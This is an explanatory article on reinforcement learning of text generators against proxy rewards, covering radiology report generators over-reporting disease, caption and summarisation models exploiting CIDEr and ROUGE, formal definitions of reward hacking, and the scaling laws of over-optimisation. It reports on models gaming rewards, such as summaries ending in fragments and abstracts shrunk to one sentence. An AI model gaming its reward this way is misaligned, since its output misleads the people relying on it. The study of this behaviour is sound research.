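# Reinforcement learning of text generators against proxy rewards: over-reporting, reward hacking and entailment checks

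## What is being trained, and what do the reward and the entailment check measure?

A text generator is a program that writes text, such as a photo caption, an article summary or an X-ray report, one word at a time. Developers usually train it first to imitate text written by people. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the program writes something, receives a score, and shifts towards writing that scores higher. This takes far more scores than human readers could supply, so the scores usually come from an automatic measure, called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want.

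Because the score is only a proxy, training can inflate whatever the score counts. The standard example is the chest X-ray report generator in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It came to name disease too often, so its designers added an entailment check, which tests whether a statement agrees with a trusted text.

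### From imitation to a score for the whole text

At each step the generator assigns a probability to every word it could write next, given the input and the words already written. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Supervised training, the imitation stage, raises the probability of the reference, which is the human-written text for that input. It does so by driving down this quantity:

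loss = − Σ log p(next reference word | input, earlier reference words)

A reference word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, describe a mismatch in this procedure called exposure bias. During training the model always continues from the reference's words (teacher forcing), but in use it has to continue from its own. An early mistake then leads it into sentences unlike any in its training data, and the errors accumulate.

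The loss is also computed word by word, while readers care about the whole text. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-word training takes no account of whether a finished X-ray report is clinically useful. If the reference reads "No pleural effusion" (no fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and the generator prefers "Small pleural effusion", it gets one word in three wrong. The loss for that word could be the same as for a harmless change of phrasing, even though the diagnosis is reversed.

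Scoring the finished text avoids both problems, because the generator writes the text itself and the score covers all of it. Most such scores count things, such as matching phrases or diagnoses, so they jump when a word changes, and ordinary training can't use them because it needs a score that changes smoothly. Reinforcement learning only needs the value of the score, so almost anything that returns a number can serve as the reward, including the result of an entailment check.

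Rennie and colleagues describe text generation in terms of reinforcement learning. The generator is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and each action is the choice of the next word. The reward comes once, when the text is complete. Training normally starts from a generator already trained with supervision, so that the texts it samples are at least readable.

### One training step

The method that most of this work relies on is the policy gradient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reduces it to a product of two things: the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a text more likely, and a number for how good that text was. With a step size α, a reward r and a baseline b, one update is

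change in parameters = α · (r − b) · ∇ log p(text)

The symbol ∇ log p(text) stands for the direction that makes the text more likely. The difference r − b is the advantage. The update raises the probability of the text when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

Suppose the policy samples two reports for the same X-ray and they score 0.50 and 0.60. Both scores are positive, so without a baseline the update raises the probability of both reports, with a slightly stronger push for the better one. With a baseline of 0.55, the advantages become −0.05 and +0.05, and the update lowers the probability of the worse report. Rennie and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the text being scored. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to one whatever the parameters are, so subtracting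 the same constant from every text's reward has no effect on average. The baseline does reduce noise, which matters because each update uses only a handful of samples.

In the simpler versions of this step, every word of the text receives the same advantage, so training reinforces every sentence of a report that scores well overall, including any false ones.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues introduced for image captions, uses the score of the policy's greedy output, the text it produces by taking the most likely word at every step. Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy one. If the greedy caption scores 0.50, a sampled caption that scores 0.62 has an advantage of +0.12, and one that scores 0.41 has an advantage of −0.09.

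Their reward was CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives rare sequences more weight. Training with this reward raised CIDEr by 17% over supervised training, from 90.9 to 106.3. ROUGE-L, which also measures overlap with human captions but was not part of the reward, rose by only 4%, from 52.3 to 54.3.

A single greedy text is a shaky yardstick when the model is weak. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, found that another choice of baseline worked better at no extra cost. The form now in wide use is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The policy writes several outputs for one input, and each output's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

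advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four reports score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.173, so the three lower-scoring reports each get an advantage of −0.58 and the top one gets +1.73. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54 give exactly the same advantages, although the top report's lead is only a tenth as large. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a small lead on the proxy as much weight in training as a large one, whether or not the lead reflects better text. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division for this reason, but it learns less from inputs on which only a rare sample succeeds.

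*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs per question, while Gundersen and colleagues used groups of eight reports per X-ray. Even with the smaller groups, their 300 training steps of 512 inputs each required about 1.2 million scored reports, which helps explain why radiologists don't do the scoring.

Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, compared self-critical training with GRPO, using CIDEr as the reward. From the same supervised model, which scored 84.3, self-critical training reached 97.6 and GRPO reached 100.0. On a much smaller dataset, self-critical training raised CIDEr but lowered two measures outside the reward, while GRPO raised all three. It is hard to tell what caused GRPO's better results, because it added more samples per image, a limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty at the same time.

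### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is a charge for moving the policy's word probabilities away from those of the model it started from. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model and β for the strength of the charge, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(text) / π₀(text)) over texts that the policy writes. If training has raised the probability of a word from 0.10 to 0.40, the log ratio for that word is log 4, or 1.39, and with β at 0.04 the charge is about 0.055. A word that has become less likely brings a small credit, but the average over the policy's own texts never falls below zero. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. A small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

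*DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better text. The penalty can be subtracted from each text's reward or added to the training objective as a separate term, as in GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04, and Gundersen and colleagues set it to 0.01. The original version of self-critical training has no such penalty. Lambert reports that many developers now turn the penalty off when they train models to reason, where the reward is often a direct check that an answer is correct. An X-ray report can't be checked this way because it can only be compared with another person's report.

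### What the score counts

Most of the scores in this field are based on precision and recall. In an invented example, a generated report lists four findings as present: a pleural effusion, an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung tissue and a partly collapsed lung. Two of them match the radiologist's reference report, which lists three findings: a pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and a broken rib.

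| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | matches ÷ findings in the generated report | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | matches ÷ findings in the reference | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.57 |
| Reporting ratio | findings in the generated report ÷ findings in the reference | 4/3 = 1.33 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. The reporting ratio, which weather forecasters call frequency bias, measures only how many findings are reported relative to the reference. A ratio above 1 means over-reporting, where the generator states that findings are present more often than the references do. A ratio of 1 does not prove accuracy, because a report with three wrong findings would also have a ratio of 1 against this reference.

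The ratio also equals recall divided by precision, because the number of matches cancels (0.67 ÷ 0.50 is again 1.33). Readers can therefore calculate it from published tables, which often give precision and recall but no count of findings. This works for micro-averages, which pool the counts from all reports and diseases before dividing. It can fail for macro-averages, which average the separate figures for each disease.

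A handcrafted reward scores text by criteria that a person has written down. The simplest kind is word overlap. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. An entity match ignores most of the wording. Miura and colleagues used a program to extract disease and anatomy terms from the generated and reference reports, then computed F1 on the terms. A label F1 depends even less on the wording. A labelling program such as CheXbert marks each disease on a fixed list as present or not in each report, and the score compares the two sets of marks.

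Several of these programs are trained models, so "handcrafted" describes the scoring rule but not every part of the program. The rule can give credit to a report that contradicts the reference. In one of Miura and colleagues' examples, the generated report describes a growing left pleural effusion, while the reference denies any effusion on the left. The entity match still gives credit for "pleural" and "effusion" because both terms occur in both reports.

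A learned reward comes from a model fitted to judgements of quality. Lambert explains that annotators usually compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a preference model to score the preferred output higher. Developers can also prompt a general language model to act as judge, though Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated preference models on tests of reward quality. GREEN, which Gundersen and colleagues used as a test measure, is a model judge that lists clinically significant errors and matched findings in a radiology report.

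Handcrafted and learned rewards are all proxies, and so are the rewards that fall between the two families. One of these is RadCliQ, which Gundersen and colleagues used to train their report generator. It is a weighted sum of scores for word overlap, entity match, disease labels and similarity of meaning, designed to agree with radiologists better than the individual scores do.

### What an entailment check tests

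Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what a premise, a text taken as true, implies about the truth of another text, the hypothesis. The verdict is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | There is a pleural effusion. | Entailment |
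| There is a small left pleural effusion. | There is a small right pleural effusion. | Neutral |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | There is no pleural effusion. | Contradiction |
| There is a pleural effusion. | There is a small left pleural effusion. | Neutral |

A sentence reporting an effusion on the left does not contradict one reporting an effusion on the right, since both can be true, and Miura and colleagues label such pairs neutral in the training data for their radiology NLI model. A radiologist who mentions only the left side may well mean that the right side is clear, but an NLI model that compares single sentences misses that implication. A check that looks only for contradictions would therefore miss an invented effusion on the right unless the reference explicitly rules it out.

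The top and bottom rows of the table use the same two sentences in opposite order, and the verdict changes because a more specific statement can entail a less specific one, but not the reverse. For this reason, Miura and colleagues had annotators judge each of 480 sentence pairs twice, with premise and hypothesis swapped.

What the check measures therefore depends on which text is the premise. If the reference is the premise and a generated sentence is the hypothesis, the check tests whether the reference supports that sentence (precision). If the roles are reversed, it tests whether the generated text covers what the reference contains (recall).

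Two texts are semantically equivalent when each entails the other. "There are left and right pleural effusions" and "There are bilateral pleural effusions" entail each other. "There is a small left pleural effusion" entails "There is a pleural effusion", but not the reverse. A semantic-equivalence term rewards a generated text for having the same meaning as the reference, even if the wording differs. Developers seldom compute this term with two entailment tests and more often use a graded measure of similarity.

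The common choice is *BERTScore* (2019). A pretrained language model turns every token in the reference and the generated text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. For each token in the reference, the method finds the most similar token in the generated text, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision is calculated the same way, starting from the generated tokens, and the F1 score combines the two. An optional weighting makes rare words count more.

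Suppose the reference is "left and right effusions" and the generated text is "bilateral effusions". With invented similarities, "bilateral" might best match "right" at 0.70 and "effusions" might match itself at 0.95, which average to a precision of 0.83. The best matches for the reference words "left", "and", "right" and "effusions" might score 0.65, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, which average to a recall of 0.68. The F1 is then 0.74. Exact word matching would count only "effusions" as a match.

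Without the optional weighting, BERTScore's F1 is symmetric, because swapping the two texts only exchanges precision and recall. It also has no separate label for contradiction. "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" differ by one word, and nearly every token in one has a close match in the other. BERTScore can therefore rate them as very similar, while a sound NLI model would label them a contradiction.

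## Why does optimising a proxy reward inflate the thing it counts?

Training on a proxy reward can cause two kinds of overestimate. The text can overstate what it describes, as when a report generator names more disease than radiologists do. The score can also rise further than the quality it is meant to measure. Either can happen without the other. An X-ray report with an invented rib fracture overstates disease even if its score drops, and a summary made of broken sentences can score too high without inventing anything.

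### Errors that cost nothing

The entity match that Miura and colleagues used gives credit for naming a finding even when the report contradicts the reference. "No pleural effusion" and "Large pleural effusion" therefore get equal scores and equal advantages, so a training step makes both more likely or both less likely, regardless of which is correct.

This blind spot explains why errors survive training, but not why they tend to over-report disease. One plausible reason is that sentences affirming a finding often contain extra terms, each of which is another chance of a match. A sentence that affirms an effusion, for example, often also mentions a side of the chest or a collapsed part of the lung.

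Image captions offer a cleaner test, because anyone can check whether an object is in the photo. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted how often captions name an absent object, out of 80 kinds, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They checked the generated captions against object labels and human captions. Five of their models came in two versions, one trained only by imitation and one that also had self-critical training on CIDEr.

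| Model | CIDEr, imitation only | CIDEr, self-critical | Captions naming an absent object, imitation only | Captions naming an absent object, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr was higher after self-critical training in all five models. The share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the photo rose in three models, stayed level in one and fell in one. The three models where it rose can all focus on particular regions of the photo, and they had invented objects the least before this training. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also found that self-critical training raises caption scores and makes models invent more objects.

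Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises invented objects too little. For a photo of a woman on the phone with no bench in sight, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87, while "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54. They also found that the models that invented more objects tended to make the mistakes a text-only model would make, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli because those words usually go together.

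One further model, by contrast, named absent objects less often than its imitation-trained counterpart (in 8.2% of captions, against 10.7%). It was rewarded for captions that a classifier could not tell from human ones, and its CIDEr was far lower (79.3 against 100.4).

The second kind of overestimate, in which the score overstates the quality of the text, occurs in summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with a reference summary, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32.

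For an article about a Formula 1 race, the reinforcement-trained model's summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's. The higher-scoring summary ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." These fragments contain words from the reference, which raise the ROUGE score whether or not they form a sentence. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports a similar loss of quality in its own experiment with a ROUGE reward.

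Newer models also exploit blind spots in the reward. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write biology abstracts with eight specified attributes, including the research area, the organism and the sample size. A language model extracted the attributes from each generated abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the request. Training raised this share, but the abstracts shrank because the reward gave no credit for anything else in them. One was a single sentence about fruit-fly larvae that matched all eight attributes, whereas real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens. MAUVE, a separate measure of how closely the generated texts resemble real ones, dropped sharply.

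Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured how often a proxy reward misses visible flaws, though in images rather than text. They assembled 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with a flaw such as a duplicated limb. A reward based on an object detector was higher for the clean image in 46 pairs, higher for the flawed one in 13, and equal in the other 143. Image generators trained on this reward got better at producing the requested objects but still produced the flaws.

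### Why F1 makes doubtful findings worth reporting

A reward can register every error and still raise the number of findings. F1 does so through its arithmetic. Written in counts, it is

F = 2TP / (reported + present)

where TP is the number of matches, "reported" is the number of findings in the generated text, and "present" is the number in the reference. Suppose the generator could add one more finding, and the probability that the reference contains it is p. On average the number of matches grows by p, and the number of reported findings grows by one:

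new F = 2(TP + p) / (reported + present + 1)

The new value is higher than the old one when

(TP + p) × (reported + present) > TP × (reported + present + 1)

Subtracting TP × (reported + present) from both sides leaves p × (reported + present) > TP. So the extra finding raises F1 when

p > TP / (reported + present) = F/2

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. Their result assumes calibrated probabilities, so findings given a probability of 30% are present 30% of the time.

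The example report in the previous section had an F1 of 0.57, so adding any finding with a probability above half that, 28.5%, would raise its expected F1. Adding a finding with a probability of 40% would raise F1 to 0.60 on average, even though the finding is more likely to be absent than present. Adding one at 20% would lower it to 0.55. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%, and it is lowest for the least accurate generators.

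Whether a low threshold leads to over-reporting depends on how many findings lie just above it. The invented example below pools 1,000 possible findings from many X-rays, and on average 164 of these findings are present.

| Probability of each finding | Possible findings | Present on average | F1 if the generator reports this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 0.71 |
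| 20% | 100 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 0.28 |

The best F1 comes from reporting the top two groups. The generator then reports 200 findings when 164 are present, a reporting ratio of 1.22. If it reported only findings that are more likely than not, the ratio would be 0.61. But if 300 findings at 25% replaced the two middle groups, the best F1 would come from leaving all 300 out, and the generator would under-report, with a ratio of 0.56.

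Reinforcement learning pushes a text generator towards this rule even though it never sets a threshold. For example, 40% of a set of X-rays that look alike might show an effusion. Imitation moves the probability of affirming an effusion towards 0.4, because the supervised loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Reports sampled from such a model affirm an effusion about as often as the references do. With F1 as the reward, affirming an effusion earns more on average for every one of these X-rays if F/2 is below 0.4. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability towards 1, where the reporting ratio for this group is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

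In the extreme case, the input gives no information about a finding. Lipton and colleagues show that the best policy for maximising F1 is then to report the finding every time. If 10% of patients have it, reporting it for everyone earns an F1 of 0.18, while never reporting it earns zero.

This matters most for macro-averaged F1, which averages a separate F1 for each label, so each label has its own threshold. Lipton and colleagues had a program tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. When they chose the thresholds to maximise macro-averaged F1, the program assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. Micro-averaged F1 has a single threshold for all labels, and a rare label with no useful evidence falls below it. A reward that averages over diseases can therefore inflate reports of rare diseases in particular.

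The F/2 rule applies when F1 is computed from counts pooled over many cases. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that a fixed threshold on the true probability is then enough to reach the optimum. In training, however, the reward usually comes from one report at a time. Each report contains few findings, so one extra finding can change its F1 a great deal, and the rule holds only roughly.

When a patient is healthy, the reference report lists no disease, so there can be no matches. A generated report that also lists no disease then gives zero divided by zero. Some scoring programs could count this as 0, in which case every report on a healthy patient would score 0 and the reward would never discourage a false finding. If the program counts it as 1 instead, a single false finding lowers the score from 1 to 0. A generator trained under the first convention has much more reason to over-report.

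The same arithmetic may explain a result from Paulus and colleagues. When they used ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. Their supervised model had a ROUGE-2 F1 of about 0.15. If the reward was the same F1, an extra word pair needed only a 7.5% chance of a match to raise the score. For ROUGE-L, where F1 was about 0.35, an extra word needed about an 18% chance.

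### The best-scoring text is partly the luckiest

Even a scorer with no systematic bias overrates the texts it ranks highest. Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an error, both drawn independently for each text from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer samples 16 texts and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning score averages about 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real when both averages are zero:

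expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality and error have equal variances, on average half of the winner's score reflects true quality, so its true quality averages about 1.25. That is better than a typical text, whose quality is 0, but the score overestimates it by about 1.25. With 1,000 samples, the winning score averages 4.58 and the true quality 2.29, so the overestimate grows to 2.29. A more accurate scorer reduces the overestimate. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5, 80% of the score would reflect true quality.

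Lipton and colleagues describe the same effect, known as the winner's curse. When developers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a limited sample, it tends to do worse on new data.

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step by reinforcing the texts that score above the baseline. Random scoring errors tend to average out over many steps because they don't consistently favour any wording. But if the proxy regularly scores a particular wording too high, the policy learns to produce that wording.

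If the scorer's errors were purely random, the text's quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly, as Gao and colleagues point out. Quality falls only if the errors become more harmful as training goes on.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means earning proxy reward through features of the text that do not make it better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

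proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each term is the policy's average reward. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy points and fewer true points than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy points (1 versus 0) but fewer true points (1 versus 2) than cleaning the other two rooms.

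Text generators choose their words at random, and the condition is far harder to meet for such policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. A proxy can therefore rank individual texts correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three texts have true qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle text has a true average of 0.6 and a proxy average of 0.5. A policy that writes the worst text 45% of the time and the best one 55% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true quality.

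By this standard nearly every useful proxy is hackable, so the definition is little help in predicting which ones will cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition for some of its results and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If human ratings are the true reward, the ROUGE-trained summariser counts as hacking under this definition, since both of its ratings fell below those of the supervised model. The caption models are harder to classify, because a caption can match the human ones better overall and still name an object that isn't in the image.

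Some reward errors do harm even without reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where a poor text earns a proxy reward above the policy's current average but below that of the best text. Suppose the policy averages 0.4, a vague report scores 0.6 and the best report scores 0.9. The proxy ranks the best report first, but training can still move towards the vague report and stall there. The paper also identifies errors that help training, so the number of errors in a reward is not a reliable measure of the harm they do.

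F1 fits awkwardly into all these definitions. It rewards a generator for reporting every finding whose probability is above F/2. Whether doing so counts as hacking depends on whether the developers actually value precision and recall in the proportion F1 does.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy earns more proxy reward. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of texts, and the team used these labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

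They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 for n = 16. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. In the best-of-n formula, the gain in quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell that quality has peaked.

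Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

They attribute most of the decline to texts unlike any in the proxy model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped improving them.

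In these experiments, a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold score also comes from a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between that model's scores and people's judgments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not remove over-optimisation.

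Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The distance the policy may move limits the gain when K is small, while the information the comparisons give about quality limits it when K is large. In the second case, moving further risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

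Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule that concerns M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy model, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and a logarithm explained 99.0%, too small a difference to tell which fits better. The square root had a clearer advantage for larger proxy models. The researchers selected or reweighted texts from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so their results show what quality a proxy can support but don't establish how much of it reinforcement learning will reach.

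The peak can come early in actual training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict the scores of an expert model and updated it between rounds of reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation still began within 200 steps in every round.

The rule for M applies only to learned rewards. More preference data doesn't improve a handcrafted reward such as ROUGE, which still gives a broken sentence the same credit.

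### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to texts that the proxy scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

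A policy can then earn a high average reward by occasionally writing a text that the proxy greatly overrates. In the invented example below, the policy raises the frequency of such texts just enough to add 10 points to its average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, the starting model reaches a score s with probability 1/s³. In the light-tailed case, the probability is e^(−s), which is far smaller at high scores.

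| Errors | Score of the overrated text | How often the policy writes it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme texts. Nearly all of its other texts stay the same, so its true quality is no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any level of reward and any KL limit above zero, although training may not find them. With light tails, the divergence does not shrink. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

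They then examined two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed, and so did most of the scores of random token sequences. A search for overrated sequences found only modest rewards, and the texts that earned them were very improbable. Because of this, using the best of them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by only roughly 0.02. The search could cover only a tiny part of all possible texts.

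Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall in a setting where light-tailed errors should be harmless. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of quality. The features a reward model overrates most, such as excessive length, may also make a text worse. In that case, a KL penalty gives no guarantee, even when extreme scores are rare.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty for heavy tails, the Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a huge ratio counts heavily even if it is rare. For the two heavy-tailed rows in the table, it is 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme text now gets the larger penalty. Zhang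 and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can inflate. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

Many rewards for reports and summaries can't have heavy tails. F1, ROUGE and the probability from an entailment check all lie between 0 and 1, so no single text can earn an enormous reward. But their errors can still depend on the quality of the text, and a text generator can gain a little reward from these errors in every report it writes.

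## Did an entailment check stop a chest X-ray report generator from over-reporting disease?

The entailment check reduced over-reporting but did not stop it. Miura and colleagues trained a generator with a reward for naming the right findings, and it reported five common findings 58% more often than radiologists did. With an entailment check in the reward, the excess was 29%, but the generator also missed more of the findings that were present.

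The researchers trained their generator on 152,173 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 2,347. They used only the findings section of each report, in which the radiologist describes what the images show. The generator was an image-captioning model extended to take several X-rays of one patient. They first trained it to imitate the radiologists' reports, then used self-critical training with different rewards to produce the versions they compared.

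### When a term earns credit

The first reward, factENT, is the entity match described earlier. It is an F1 score in which a disease or anatomy term counts as a match if the other report also contains it.

The second reward, factENTNLI, is also an F1 score but has a different rule for when a term counts. Take a term e in a sentence h. The program uses BERTScore to find the sentence in the other report that is most similar to h. That sentence becomes the premise, h becomes the hypothesis, and an NLI model gives a verdict. The term then counts as follows:

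1 if the other report contains e and the verdict is not contradiction

1 if the verdict is entailment

0 otherwise

| Verdict | The other report contains the term | The other report lacks the term |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Counts | Counts |
| Neutral | Counts | Does not count |
| Contradiction | Does not count | Does not count |

The check therefore removes credit for a shared term when the sentences contradict each other, and gives credit for a term missing from the other report if the sentence containing it follows from that report. For example, "bilateral" can earn credit when the reference mentions left and right effusions.

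Miura and colleagues illustrate the rule with the report, mentioned earlier, that describes a growing left pleural effusion although the reference denies one. The two reports share only the terms "pleural" and "effusion", and factENT is 33.3%, which implies that they contain 12 terms in total, since 2 × 2 / 12 = 0.333. Under factENTNLI, the program pairs the false sentence with "There is no left pleural effusion", labels the pair a contradiction, and removes the credit for both terms. If no other sentence earns credit by entailment, precision and the score both drop to zero.

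This result depends on which premise BERTScore picks. Another sentence in the reference mentions a large effusion on the right. If BERTScore had paired the false sentence with that one, the correct verdict would have been neutral and both terms would have kept their credit.

The check relies on explicit denials, so radiology reports suit it better than most texts. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) note in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* that denials are critical in these reports because they tell the referring doctor that a suspected disease is absent. Many reports contain stock sentences that rule out several diseases at once.

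Miura and colleagues did not train on the factual reward alone. They minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

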